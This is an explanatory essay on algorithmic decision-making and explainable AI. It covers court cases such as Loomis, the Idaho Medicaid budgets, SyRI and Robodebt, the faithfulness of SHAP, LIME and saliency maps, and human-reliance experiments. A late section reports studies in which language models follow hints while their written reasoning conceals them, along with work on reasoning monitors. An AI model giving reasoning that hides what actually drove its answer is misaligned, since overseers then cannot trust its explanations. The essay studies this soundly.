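In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's challenge to a judge's use of COMPAS, a tool whose scoring method was secret. COMPAS rates defendants from one to ten on three kinds of risk, including violent reoffending. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three scales. The judge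 ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to a total of six years' confinement and five years' supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he could not check the accuracy of his scores because COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, would not disclose how it weighted the factors. He had received the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers, mostly about his criminal record. The court held that this was enough, since he could correct the answers and argue that other facts made the scores wrong.

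The court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and from treating them as the deciding factor in whether a person can safely remain in the community. Reports containing the scores must include warnings that the tool's weights are secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about racial disparities. They also had to include a notice that nobody had yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

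Loomis and the state disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. Disclosing the model would have settled this but probably would not have changed the result, because the court approved of using gender to improve accuracy.

The sentencing judge said he would have given exactly the same sentence without COMPAS. This is weak evidence, because he had cited the tool when passing sentence and made the statement only after Loomis challenged him. But Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have contested the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS.

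The rulings in Loomis and Houston probably differed largely because of how much the score mattered to the decision. In Houston, the district had made low scores a ground for dismissal. The two courts accepted similar levels of secrecy about the models but differed on how the scores could be used. The remedy in Loomis was a set of warnings, which work only if judges take them seriously.

### Care budgets in Idaho

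Idaho's Medicaid programme helps adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community instead of in institutions. Software sets each person's annual care budget. Participants alleged that the state had cut budgets by as much as 42% without explanation, in a complaint posted by the ACLU of Idaho (2019), whose lawyers represent them. According to the group's case page, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state called the reasons "trade secrets" until a court ordered it to disclose the formula.

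The formula was a simple, interpretable model, and the state attached a copy of the calculation to its budget notices. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives the example of a participant called K.C., whose calculation for 2011–12 started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, for a total of $30,167.94 before further adjustments. A participant could follow every step and still not know why the budget had fallen from the previous year, or why K.C.'s age reduced her budget by $3,190.68.

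The amounts came from very poor data. The state started with 3,512 records, but its statistical software could use only 733 of them. Staff had thrown out some 1,300 records because they were plainly wrong. Others had no matching Medicaid number, and one listed a participant's budget as $24 million. The area around Caldwell was underrepresented. The state knew it should recalculate the tool every year but had not done so.

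Idaho officials estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15% of participants too small a budget. When staff used to reconsider budgets individually, they raised 62% of the ones they reconsidered. That rate is much higher probably because people were more likely to ask for reconsideration when something was wrong, so it doesn't show that most of the state's budgets were too low.

Participants also needed to check the assessment that supplied the inputs. An assessor used a copyrighted booklet to score them on tasks such as dressing, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state let participants look at relevant questions but did not let them copy the questions or use the booklet at an appeal hearing. If the assessor had relied on someone else's comments to conclude that a participant had become better at dressing, the proposed notice did not clearly require the assessor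 to say so. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and many could not have managed an appeal alone.

In March 2016, Judge B. Lynn Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits, violating their right to due process. He ordered the state to produce plans for improving and testing the tool, giving participants access to the relevant parts of the booklet, defining the standard for appeals, and finding each participant a suitable representative. The court's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) followed a settlement on disclosing the budget methods to participants and the public.

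K.C. already had a technical explanation of her budget, so another would have changed little. The plaintiffs won by gaining access to the data behind the formula and the people who had built it, but their win did not give Idaho a working replacement.

The state agreed to develop one and chose an assessment called the SIS-A, but its publisher refused to let participants see the user's manual. In 2023 a magistrate judge ruled that withholding the manual throughout the process was "antithetical to principles of due process", as quoted by the ACLU of Idaho. The publisher then stopped working with the state. A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had reviewed the SIS-A, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025). Nobody seems to have foreseen the problem, which asking for the manual before choosing the tool would have prevented.

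Winmill held the state in contempt in March 2025 for missing a 2022 deadline, although he accepted that it had made serious efforts. He ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring. After thirteen years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when supervising settlements like this one. The court had also appointed a special master, an independent official who helps carry out a settlement. The ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) announced public sessions that Idaho Medicaid held in September 2025 on choosing another assessment. The following January, the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) described the state as back at "square one" on a new budget model.

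The most useful protection in the meantime has been a settlement term that lets participants keep a budget calculated under the previous system if it is higher. They can do this without waiting for a better model or successfully challenging the old one.

### SyRI and the decision tree nobody could see

SyRI was a Dutch government system for detecting welfare, tax and labour-law fraud. It linked files from several public bodies, compared them with a risk model, and produced reports on people who seemed worth investigating. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, housing and property. Authorities could keep a report for up to two years and did not have to tell the person about it.

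The claimants were civil society groups and two individuals, later joined by a trade union. They asked the court to stop the system altogether, rather than to have a particular report explained or reversed. They suspected that the system used deep learning, a form of machine learning based on large neural networks. The state replied that the system was a simple decision tree but would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection.

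In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court said it could not check the state's description of SyRI, a government system for detecting fraud. The court assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the law would allow it. It held that the legislation failed to strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and the right to private life, because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The legislation therefore had no binding effect. Privacy First, one of the claimants, says the government did not appeal and that several municipalities had stopped using SyRI in 2019.

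If SyRI really was a simple decision tree, the state may have lost partly because it hid a model its own experts understood. It could have asked to show the model to the judges in confidence, much as EU law now provides for trade secrets in disputes over automated decisions. The judges could then have checked whether it was a simple decision tree. The legislation might still have failed, because it left people unaware that the authorities had a report on them.

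The court reviewed the SyRI legislation, and nobody had to prove that the system had wrongly flagged a particular person. The judgment does not establish how many of SyRI's reports were wrong.

### Robodebt: a simple rule that was unlawful

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple calculation. From 2015, the government compared welfare recipients' reported income with their annual income in tax records. If the figures did not match and the person did not supply other evidence, it divided the annual income by 26 and assumed that the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

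Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and then claimed benefits for 13 fortnights with no earnings. Averaging their annual income of A$26,000 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which they truthfully reported no earnings, so the government would conclude that they owed money for overpaid benefits.

Australian law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight. The annual total was often correct, but it did not show fortnightly earnings. People could defend themselves with payslips, but some of these were years old, and many people no longer had them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that early letters were unclear and left out the phone number of the team that dealt with these cases.

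Deanna Amato, who had received student payments, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government agreed to court orders declaring that averaged income alone could not establish that she owed the money. In 2020 it promised to refund about A$721 million. The court approved a A$112 million class action settlement in 2021, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

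In July 2023, a royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. From 2017, members of a review tribunal set aside individual debts for the same reason. The government did not appeal those decisions, so it avoided a public ruling that might have stopped the scheme. It kept using averaging for other people.

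A plain explanation would have helped some recipients. Someone who had worked for only six months could have seen the mistake in "we divided your yearly income by 26". But officials already understood the rule, and some recipients had already persuaded a tribunal that it was wrong. Large-scale refunds came only after a court case that the government could not confine to one person's debt. An explainable model does not protect people from an organisation that keeps applying a rule it knows is doubtful.

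### nH Predict and the problem with appeal rates

In November 2023, the families of two people who had died sued the US insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict. The software estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with earlier patients. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the software's predictions in place of doctors' judgement to cut off payment for nursing care, and told employees to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. They also say patients who asked for the reports behind these decisions were refused them. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and says the tool only helps staff and families plan care.

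Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed the other two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, to proceed. He did not rule on whether the plaintiffs' allegations were true.

The contract claim depends on who made the decisions. According to UnitedHealth's policy documents, clinical staff and physicians would make them. An explanation of why nH Predict predicted 17 days for a patient would not show whether a doctor considered allowing 25. Records of how often staff departed from the predictions, and what happened to those who did, would be much better evidence.

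A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The insurer's use of automation also grew in those years, but the rates do not separate the effect of nH Predict from that of other changes.

The plaintiffs' most quoted claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The share of all denials that were wrong could then be anywhere from 0.18%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to 99.98%, if every one was incorrect. The appeals therefore provide almost no information about the overall error rate, although 18 reversals out of 20 would be a good reason to review a random sample of the other 9,980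 denials.

### Workday and patterns no applicant can see

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says employers, not Workday, make the hiring decisions.

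In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had handed part of the hiring process over to its software, as Mobley alleges. As in the SCHUFA case, this could put responsibility on the company that knows how the tool works.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Workday had said in its filings that employers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. In July she extended the group to people screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired, and ordered Workday to identify the customers that had switched on its AI features. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

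As Kroll and colleagues pointed out, people cannot detect discrimination from the decisions about themselves alone, so even a faithful explanation of one rejection could leave the age claim unresolved. Someone has to compare results for many applicants of different ages with similar qualifications. They also need to know which features each employer used, since two employers with the same software may have screened people quite differently.

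## Tests of whether explanations match the model

In most of these disputes, the people affected could not examine the model. Researchers with access to the model can test, without human subjects, whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computed. They can remove the inputs identified as important in the explanation, scramble the model, try the method on a model whose workings they already know, or repeat the explanation after a small change to the case. These tests have exposed serious faults in popular explanation methods, though some of the tests have also proved faulty.

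### How Shapley values divide a prediction

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, call SHAP and LIME the most common explanation methods in practice. SHAP is a feature attribution method based on Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. The players here are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output and a reference output. The share of input *i* is

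$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all *n* inputs, and *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*. *v(S)* is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and all the others have reference values. The square bracket is therefore the change in output from switching input *i* to the applicant's value after the inputs in *S* have switched. The fraction weights each group so that the result is the average change over every order of switching.

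The lender's model has two inputs, so they can be switched in only two orders. The reference is low debt and a long time in the job, which gives a risk of 0.10. Switching debt first raises the risk to 0.20, and then switching job tenure raises it to 0.40. In the other order, switching job tenure raises the risk to 0.15, and then switching debt raises it to 0.40.

- Debt: (0.10 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.175
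- Time in the job: (0.20 + 0.05) ÷ 2 = 0.125

The shares add up to 0.30, the amount by which the applicant's risk exceeds the reference.

The result depends heavily on the reference. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with a borrower who also has high debt but has been in the job a long time, and whose risk is 0.20, which the lender accepts. Debt is the same for both, so its share is zero, and short job tenure gets the whole difference of 0.20. Both calculations are correct. SHAP usually averages over many reference cases from the data, which makes the choice of reference harder to notice but no less important.

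Even with a fixed reference, the shares leave out a lot. Here is the lender's model next to an invented one:

| | Lender's model | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt, long time in the job | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| High debt, long time in the job | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Low debt, short time in the job | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| High debt, short time in the job | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Share of debt | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Share of job tenure | 0.125 | 0.125 |

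An applicant refused by either model would get the same attribution. Changing either fact alone would bring the risk below the limit of 0.30 under the lender's model, but not under the invented one.

### What a counterfactual adds

A counterfactual explanation distinguishes the two models. For the lender's applicant, either change alone would have reversed the refusal. Anyone with access to the model can check this by running it twice.

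A counterfactual still describes the model, not the world. An applicant who replaces a bank loan with money borrowed from a relative, which the lender cannot see, lowers the score without becoming any more likely to repay. People also cannot always change one fact at a time. By the time the nurse has been in the job for two years, the debt will be different too, and the lender may have retrained its model. With fifty inputs, there can be thousands of possible counterfactuals. Sovrano and colleagues note that each method for choosing among them depends on how it measures the distance between two cases and on which inputs it assumes people can change independently.

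Neither the attribution nor the counterfactual shows whether the refusal was correct or lawful. That depends on how many such borrowers repay, on the law and on how the rule affects different groups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) states that post hoc explanations cannot certify that a model is fair.

### LIME and saliency maps

LIME makes many altered copies of a case and runs the model on them. It gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation.

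For the lender, only four copies are possible. If LIME gives the applicant's own case a weight of 1, a copy with one change 0.5, and the copy with both changes 0.25, the best linear fit assigns 0.20 to debt and 0.15 to job tenure. If all four count equally, the figures are 0.175 and 0.125, which in this case equal the Shapley values. As the weight on the more distant copies shrinks towards zero, the figures approach 0.25 and 0.20, the amounts by which the risk would fall if only that factor changed. The developer who chooses the weights therefore influences the explanation. Real models have too many possible copies to try, so LIME draws a random sample, and two runs on the same case can give different answers.

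Saliency maps are heat maps that developers use to explain a model's outputs about images. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's score would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter or darker. Other kinds average or combine gradients to get a cleaner map. When a map highlights a tumour, the model may have responded to something else in the same area, even if the map looks convincing.

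### Removing the important inputs

If an explanation is faithful, removing the inputs it ranks highest should change the output more than removing others. For the refused applicant, setting debt to its reference value lowers the risk by 0.25, and doing the same with job tenure lowers it by 0.20. The Shapley values rank debt first, so they pass this test, although they understate the effect of both.

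With an image, researchers typically blank out pixels in order of claimed importance and record how quickly the model's accuracy falls. But a chest X-ray with grey squares is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model may fail because the image is strange and not because the missing pixels mattered. "Remove and Retrain" avoids this by removing the inputs from the training data as well and training a new model, but that new model is not the one the researchers wanted to explain. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, add that people often use post hoc explanations precisely where they have no access to the underlying model.

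### Inputs that matter only to the calculation

Removal tests also have a deeper problem. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that popular explanation methods give credit to inputs that have no statistical connection with the outcome. Their example is a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age.

Suppose normal blood pressure is 120 at age 30 and 140 at age 70, and the disease adds 20 at any age. A reading of 140 then indicates disease in a 30-year-old but is normal in a 70-year-old. Age alone doesn't help predict who is ill, but a good model needs it to interpret the reading. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to suppress irrelevant variation in another input.

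Haufe and colleagues cite mathematical results showing that LIME, common versions of SHAP, several gradient methods and counterfactual explanations can all attribute importance to suppressors. Removing a suppressor makes the model's predictions worse, so the attribution passes a removal test for faithfulness. A doctor who knows that a disease is unrelated to age might reject a sound prediction because age appears near the top of the list. A regulator who sees that a hiring model uses applicants' sex might be unable to tell whether the model favours one sex or is correcting another input for differences between the sexes. Haufe and colleagues conclude that people cannot use these methods in any straightforward way to establish whether a decision was right.

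This is a criticism of what people infer from an attribution. The model uses age in its calculation, so an explanation that lists age is faithful. The mistake is to assume that a listed input must be evidence about the outcome. Doctors are likely to make that assumption, and developers have encouraged it. The paper that introduced LIME uses the example of a hypothetical doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis of flu after seeing which symptoms counted for and against it.

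Explanations can still help people find faults in a model. The Berlin research institute BIFOLD describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark that often appeared in horse pictures. A map that highlights the watermark gives a developer good reason to suspect this fault, which the developer can confirm by removing the watermark and checking whether the model still recognises the horse.

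### Models and data with known workings

The cleanest way to test an explanation method is to use it on a model whose workings are known, as with the lender's table. Real models are too complicated for this, so researchers often build artificial data. For example, they have added synthetic lesions to brain MRI scans so that they know which pixels carry information about the diagnosis. They can then check whether the explanation highlights the lesion.

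In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) used this kind of controlled experiment and found that explanations of deep learning models were driven by how visually prominent a feature was, not by how much it revealed about the right answer. Haufe and colleagues describe the same bias, reporting that explanation methods highlighted certain image features whether these were informative, pure noise, or absent from the training data.

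A faithful explanation method can still score poorly on artificial data. The network might have learned to recognise lesions from a blurred edge that the researchers added by accident. A faithful explanation would then highlight the edge and be marked wrong for missing the lesion. Researchers can reduce this risk by checking that the network still recognises lesions without the edge. Tests that compare explanations with human opinion also call for caution. Rawal and colleagues report that their method and SHAP agree best with people's annotations of which passages mattered in legal judgments, scoring 0.77 and 0.74 on a scale where guessing gives about 0.5. Such agreement is useful for checking whether a model reasons like a lawyer, but it does not measure faithfulness.

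### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. They replaced the parameters of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, until no learned parameters remained. A map that explains what the network learned should change completely.

Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed as the model's layers were randomized, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. Some other methods gave mixed results. With Integrated Gradients, viewers could still make out a bird's shape after several layers had been randomized, though the pattern of positive and negative values no longer resembled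 the original.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt", and trained networks to memorise the wrong answers. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. A doctor could not tell from such a map whether the model had learned anything.

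*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later made the verdict on particular methods less certain by showing that the test's result depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, any reasonable map will highlight that object, whatever the model has learned. The follow-up used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on these pictures, and Guided Backpropagation's maps focused on the relevant object. A method can therefore fail the original test because of the images used. Passing does not prove much either, because a map can change with the model and still be wrong about it.

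### Small changes and stability scores

An applicant whose recorded income is wrong by 1% should probably not receive a completely different explanation. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, turn this idea into a score they call the Credibility Index via Explanation Stability. They make 20 copies of a case, add small random errors to its numerical inputs, typically around 3%, and compare the SHAP values before and after. Changes to the most important inputs count more. The score for a case is

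$$\text{CIES}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\text{average weighted change in the explanation}}{\text{weighted size of the original explanation}}\right)$$

The weights are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, in order of importance. With the lender's two inputs, debt has a weight of two thirds and job tenure one third, so the original explanation has a weighted size of 0.158. If a small error swapped the two shares, giving job tenure 0.175 and debt 0.125, the weighted change would be 0.05 and the score about 0.68. A score near 0.7 can therefore mean that the main reason for the decision has changed.

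Văduva and colleagues tested four kinds of tree-based model on data about phone customers, German borrowers and company employees. Average scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.97. The lowest average came from a model that predicted which employees would leave, after the researchers had added artificial examples of leavers to balance the data. Scores for individual employees under that model ranged from 0 to 0.89, so some explanations failed the test completely despite the average of 0.70. For the German borrowers, average scores were between 0.89 and 0.97, but 13 of the 20 facts about each borrower were categories, such as the purpose of the loan, and the test left these unchanged.

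A high stability score does not rule out a useless or wrong explanation. A method would score a perfect 1 if it gave every applicant the same explanation, or if its explanations were consistently unfaithful. In the employee data, explanations of one random forest scored 0.94 for stability, but the model's predictions were of little use. Its accuracy was 83.7%, while always predicting that employees would stay would have been right 83.9% of the time, because only 16.1% left. The index is best for finding cases that need a second look.

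*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes giving users this sort of information along with the explanation. The card would state how robust the explanation is and what people can and cannot conclude from it. This would make the provider responsible for preventing misreadings. That seems right, because a loan officer has no way to work out that a Shapley share of 0.125 does not predict the effect of a longer time in the job.

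### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation tools at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. They cared whether the methods chose the same top inputs, ranked them in the same order and agreed on the direction of each one's effect. They did not mind if the numbers differed, because LIME and SHAP use different scales.

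The researchers turned these concerns into measures. The simplest is the proportion of top inputs that two explanations share, so two top-five lists with three inputs in common score 0.6. They then compared six explanation methods on eight models and four real datasets, and found frequent disagreement across types of model and data. In 86% of the responses to a separate survey of 24 data scientists, people either picked an explanation by a rule of thumb, such as a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. The percentages are rough because the samples were small and limited to people who already used the tools, but the finding that methods disagree does not depend on them.

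Sometimes two conflicting explanations are both right because they measure different things. Rawal and colleagues give the example of a 30-year-old whom a model rated as having a 23.5% chance of diabetes. SHAP indicated that the person's age raised the predicted risk, while their own method, Rule of Thumb, indicated that it lowered it. SHAP measures how the output changes when the age changes, and Rule of Thumb measures what output someone should expect on learning that the person is 30. A doctor who sees only one chart would not know that the other gives the opposite result.

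Rule of Thumb has the practical advantage of needing only a record of past inputs and outputs. By default, SHAP runs the model 500 more times to explain one prediction, and LIME runs it 5,000 times. But Rule of Thumb can attribute a prediction to a variable that was never an input to the model, if that variable correlates with the model's outputs. This could help an auditor looking for discrimination, but it would mislead an applicant who wants to know which record to correct.

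*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This would help the data scientists in the interviews, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. It is also hard to test which method is more faithful, because the tests disagree too. This problem has its own literature, including *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). A developer can choose the test on which a favoured method does best. Companies can also manipulate explanations to make a model look better than it is, a danger that the German AI research centre DFKI raised in *ICML 2025* (2025).

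### What attributions provably cannot do

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of attribution methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can be no better than guessing at predicting how a model will respond to a change. These methods are complete, meaning that the shares they assign to the inputs add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the reference cases. They are also linear, meaning that if a model adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on its own effect.

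To see why, suppose a model uses only income, and gives an applicant a risk of 0.40 and the reference cases an average risk of 0.25. Completeness requires income's share to be 0.15, the difference between the two. The share is the same whether a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's risk, lower it or make no difference, because it depends only on those two risks.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary around the applicant's value and that some reference cases lie outside the range of changes the user is interested in. It also assumes that the possible models are flexible enough to behave in any given way near the applicant and compensate for it elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this last condition, but linear models do not.

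Suppose a user wants to tell from an attribution whether raising an input raises or lowers the output. Bilodeau and colleagues show that if the user's rule is guaranteed to recognise at least 80% of one kind of case, whatever the model, it can guarantee recognising at most 20% of the other kind. A user who ignored the attribution and randomly guessed the first kind 80% of the time would do equally well.

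This guarantee concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues checked whether attributions work well on the models people use. They proved that for a family of very simple curves, the attribution had the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance at predicting whether increasing an input would raise the output, or whether the input made much difference. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

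These results are hard to reconcile with the top marks Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP for including every input that influences the output and no others, at least if "influences" means that changing the input would change the output. They do not make Shapley values wrong as a way of dividing up a difference, and in the lender's model both shares have the right sign. But to find out how changing an input would affect the output, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing it and running the model again. A lender cannot run this simpler and better test if its provider sends only scores and attributions.

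*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that bad algorithms do not cause such negative findings. At a minimum, it requires an explanation to rule out at least one model that the prediction alone leaves possible. The lender's attribution meets this requirement, because the two shares imply that high debt alone would give a risk 0.05 higher than a short time in the job alone. That rules out many models, but not the invented one in which neither change would be enough.

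### How much accuracy interpretable models give up

An interpretable model does not need a post hoc explanation. For tabular data, meaning facts that fit in the columns of a spreadsheet, an organisation usually loses little or no accuracy by using an interpretable model.

Much of the evidence concerns additive models, which draw a separate curve for each input and add up the results. An additive model with only single-input curves would get the lender's refused applicant wrong, but newer versions can include selected pairs of inputs and would reproduce the table exactly. Rich Caruana and colleagues used such a model in their 2015 study of pneumonia. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it gave the higher risk to the one who died about 85.8% of the time, compared with 84.6% for a random forest, a standard black-box method, and 84.3% for logistic regression. The additive model had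 also learned the misleading pattern about asthma, but doctors could see it on a graph and remove it.

In a larger study published in 2025, Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning methods on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Models simpler than these can also do well when outcomes are hard to predict. COMPAS, the secret tool in the Loomis case, predicted correctly about 65% of the time for defendants in a Florida county. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed in 2018 that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was correct about 67% of the time.

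Benchmark results may not hold at a particular hospital or bank, and a small average difference can matter across millions of decisions. The evidence also does not apply to scans, speech or free text, where deep networks have a large advantage. Still, it supports Cynthia Rudin's view that a lender should try an interpretable model before paying for a black box and software to explain it.

A model that serves as its own explanation has no faithfulness problem, but it can still have suppressors. Haufe and colleagues point out that even a linear model can put a large weight on a suppressor, an input that has no connection with the outcome. Someone who reads the weights as a list of causes will misunderstand the model.

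### Reasons written by language models

A language model's explanation of its own answer is another output of the model. It may describe what led to the answer, or only give a plausible justification for an answer the model reached in some other way. In either case, a fluent explanation makes the model look easier to check than one that returns only a number, such as 0.40.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed language models a series of example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, and wrote explanations that supported it. Of 426 explanations for these biased answers, only one mentioned the pattern.

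Newer "reasoning" models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether these steps are any more reliable. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length and detail don't indicate faithfulness. Further training to answer correctly raised the rate of acknowledgement at first, but the rate soon levelled off.

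Later work suggests that task difficulty matters. In August 2025 the evaluation group METR repeated the experiment with hints so complicated that models had to work through them in writing, and the reasoning almost always showed that the model had used the hint. In December 2025 OpenAI published tests of models including GPT-5. Some of these tests changed a detail of the task that affected the model's behaviour and checked whether a second model could detect this from the written reasoning. Reading the reasoning was considerably more informative than looking only at actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Stronger models have since replaced the ones in these studies, and the rates may differ for them.

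For decisions about people, the simple hints are probably the closer comparison. A name or postcode can influence a language model that assesses loan applications without the model having to work anything out. The model could write a sensible explanation about debt and job tenure, and the applicant could not tell that the name had made the difference. The lender can test for this by changing only the name, running the application many times with each name, and comparing the decisions.

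Researchers also try to read a model's internal activity directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reported that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting from trying to explain networks completely, which had proved hard, to safety uses that could produce results within a year and a half. According to Lindsey, the team has had more success with tools that turn internal activity into readable text, and Anthropic is using them to build monitors for deployed models, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The text they produce is itself a post hoc explanation, so its faithfulness also needs testing. A lender that rents a language model over the internet usually cannot see its internal activity and has to rely on varying the inputs.

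## Experiments on people who decide with explained advice

Even a faithful explanation may not improve a loan officer's decisions, so researchers also run experiments in which people make decisions using an AI system's advice, with or without an explanation. Explanations often make people more willing to follow the advice, but less often help them tell right advice from wrong. They do so mainly when they are easy to check.

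### How the experiments work

In the usual design, a participant first judges a case alone, for example whether a hotel review is fake. The participant then sees the AI's answer and may change their own. Randomly chosen participants also see an explanation. The researchers know the correct answer to each case, so they can score both the first decision and the final one. In a simpler version, participants see the advice from the start and decide only once.

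*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should. Twenty had participants decide before and after seeing the advice, four had them decide only once, and some did both. Twenty recruited people without relevant expertise. Seven used a simulated AI, which lets researchers control exactly how often the advice is wrong but may not behave like a real system.

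### Trust, understanding and good decisions

Researchers measure at least five different things, and an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | What a loan officer would do |
|---|---|
| Stated trust | Rate the statement "I trust this model" |
| Satisfaction | Rate how clear or helpful the explanation is |
| Ability to predict the model | Guess what risk the model will give the next applicant |
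| Reliance | Follow the advice or overrule it |
| Accuracy | Make a decision that turns out to be right |

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave the right answer 75% of the time. It explained its answer by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

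In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. They trusted the AI slightly more when it showed similar meals than when it listed ingredients, but predicted its answers equally well with either explanation. In another, 102 people judged the meals themselves, most of them with explained advice. They trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, and 63% preferred that version. But when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 63% of the time with similar meals and 48% with the ingredient list. Choosing the explanation that these users trusted more would therefore have left more of the AI's errors uncorrected.

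Explanations helped overall. People were right 74% of the time with explained advice, 68% with advice alone and 46% with no AI. But they would have scored about 74% by always agreeing with the AI.

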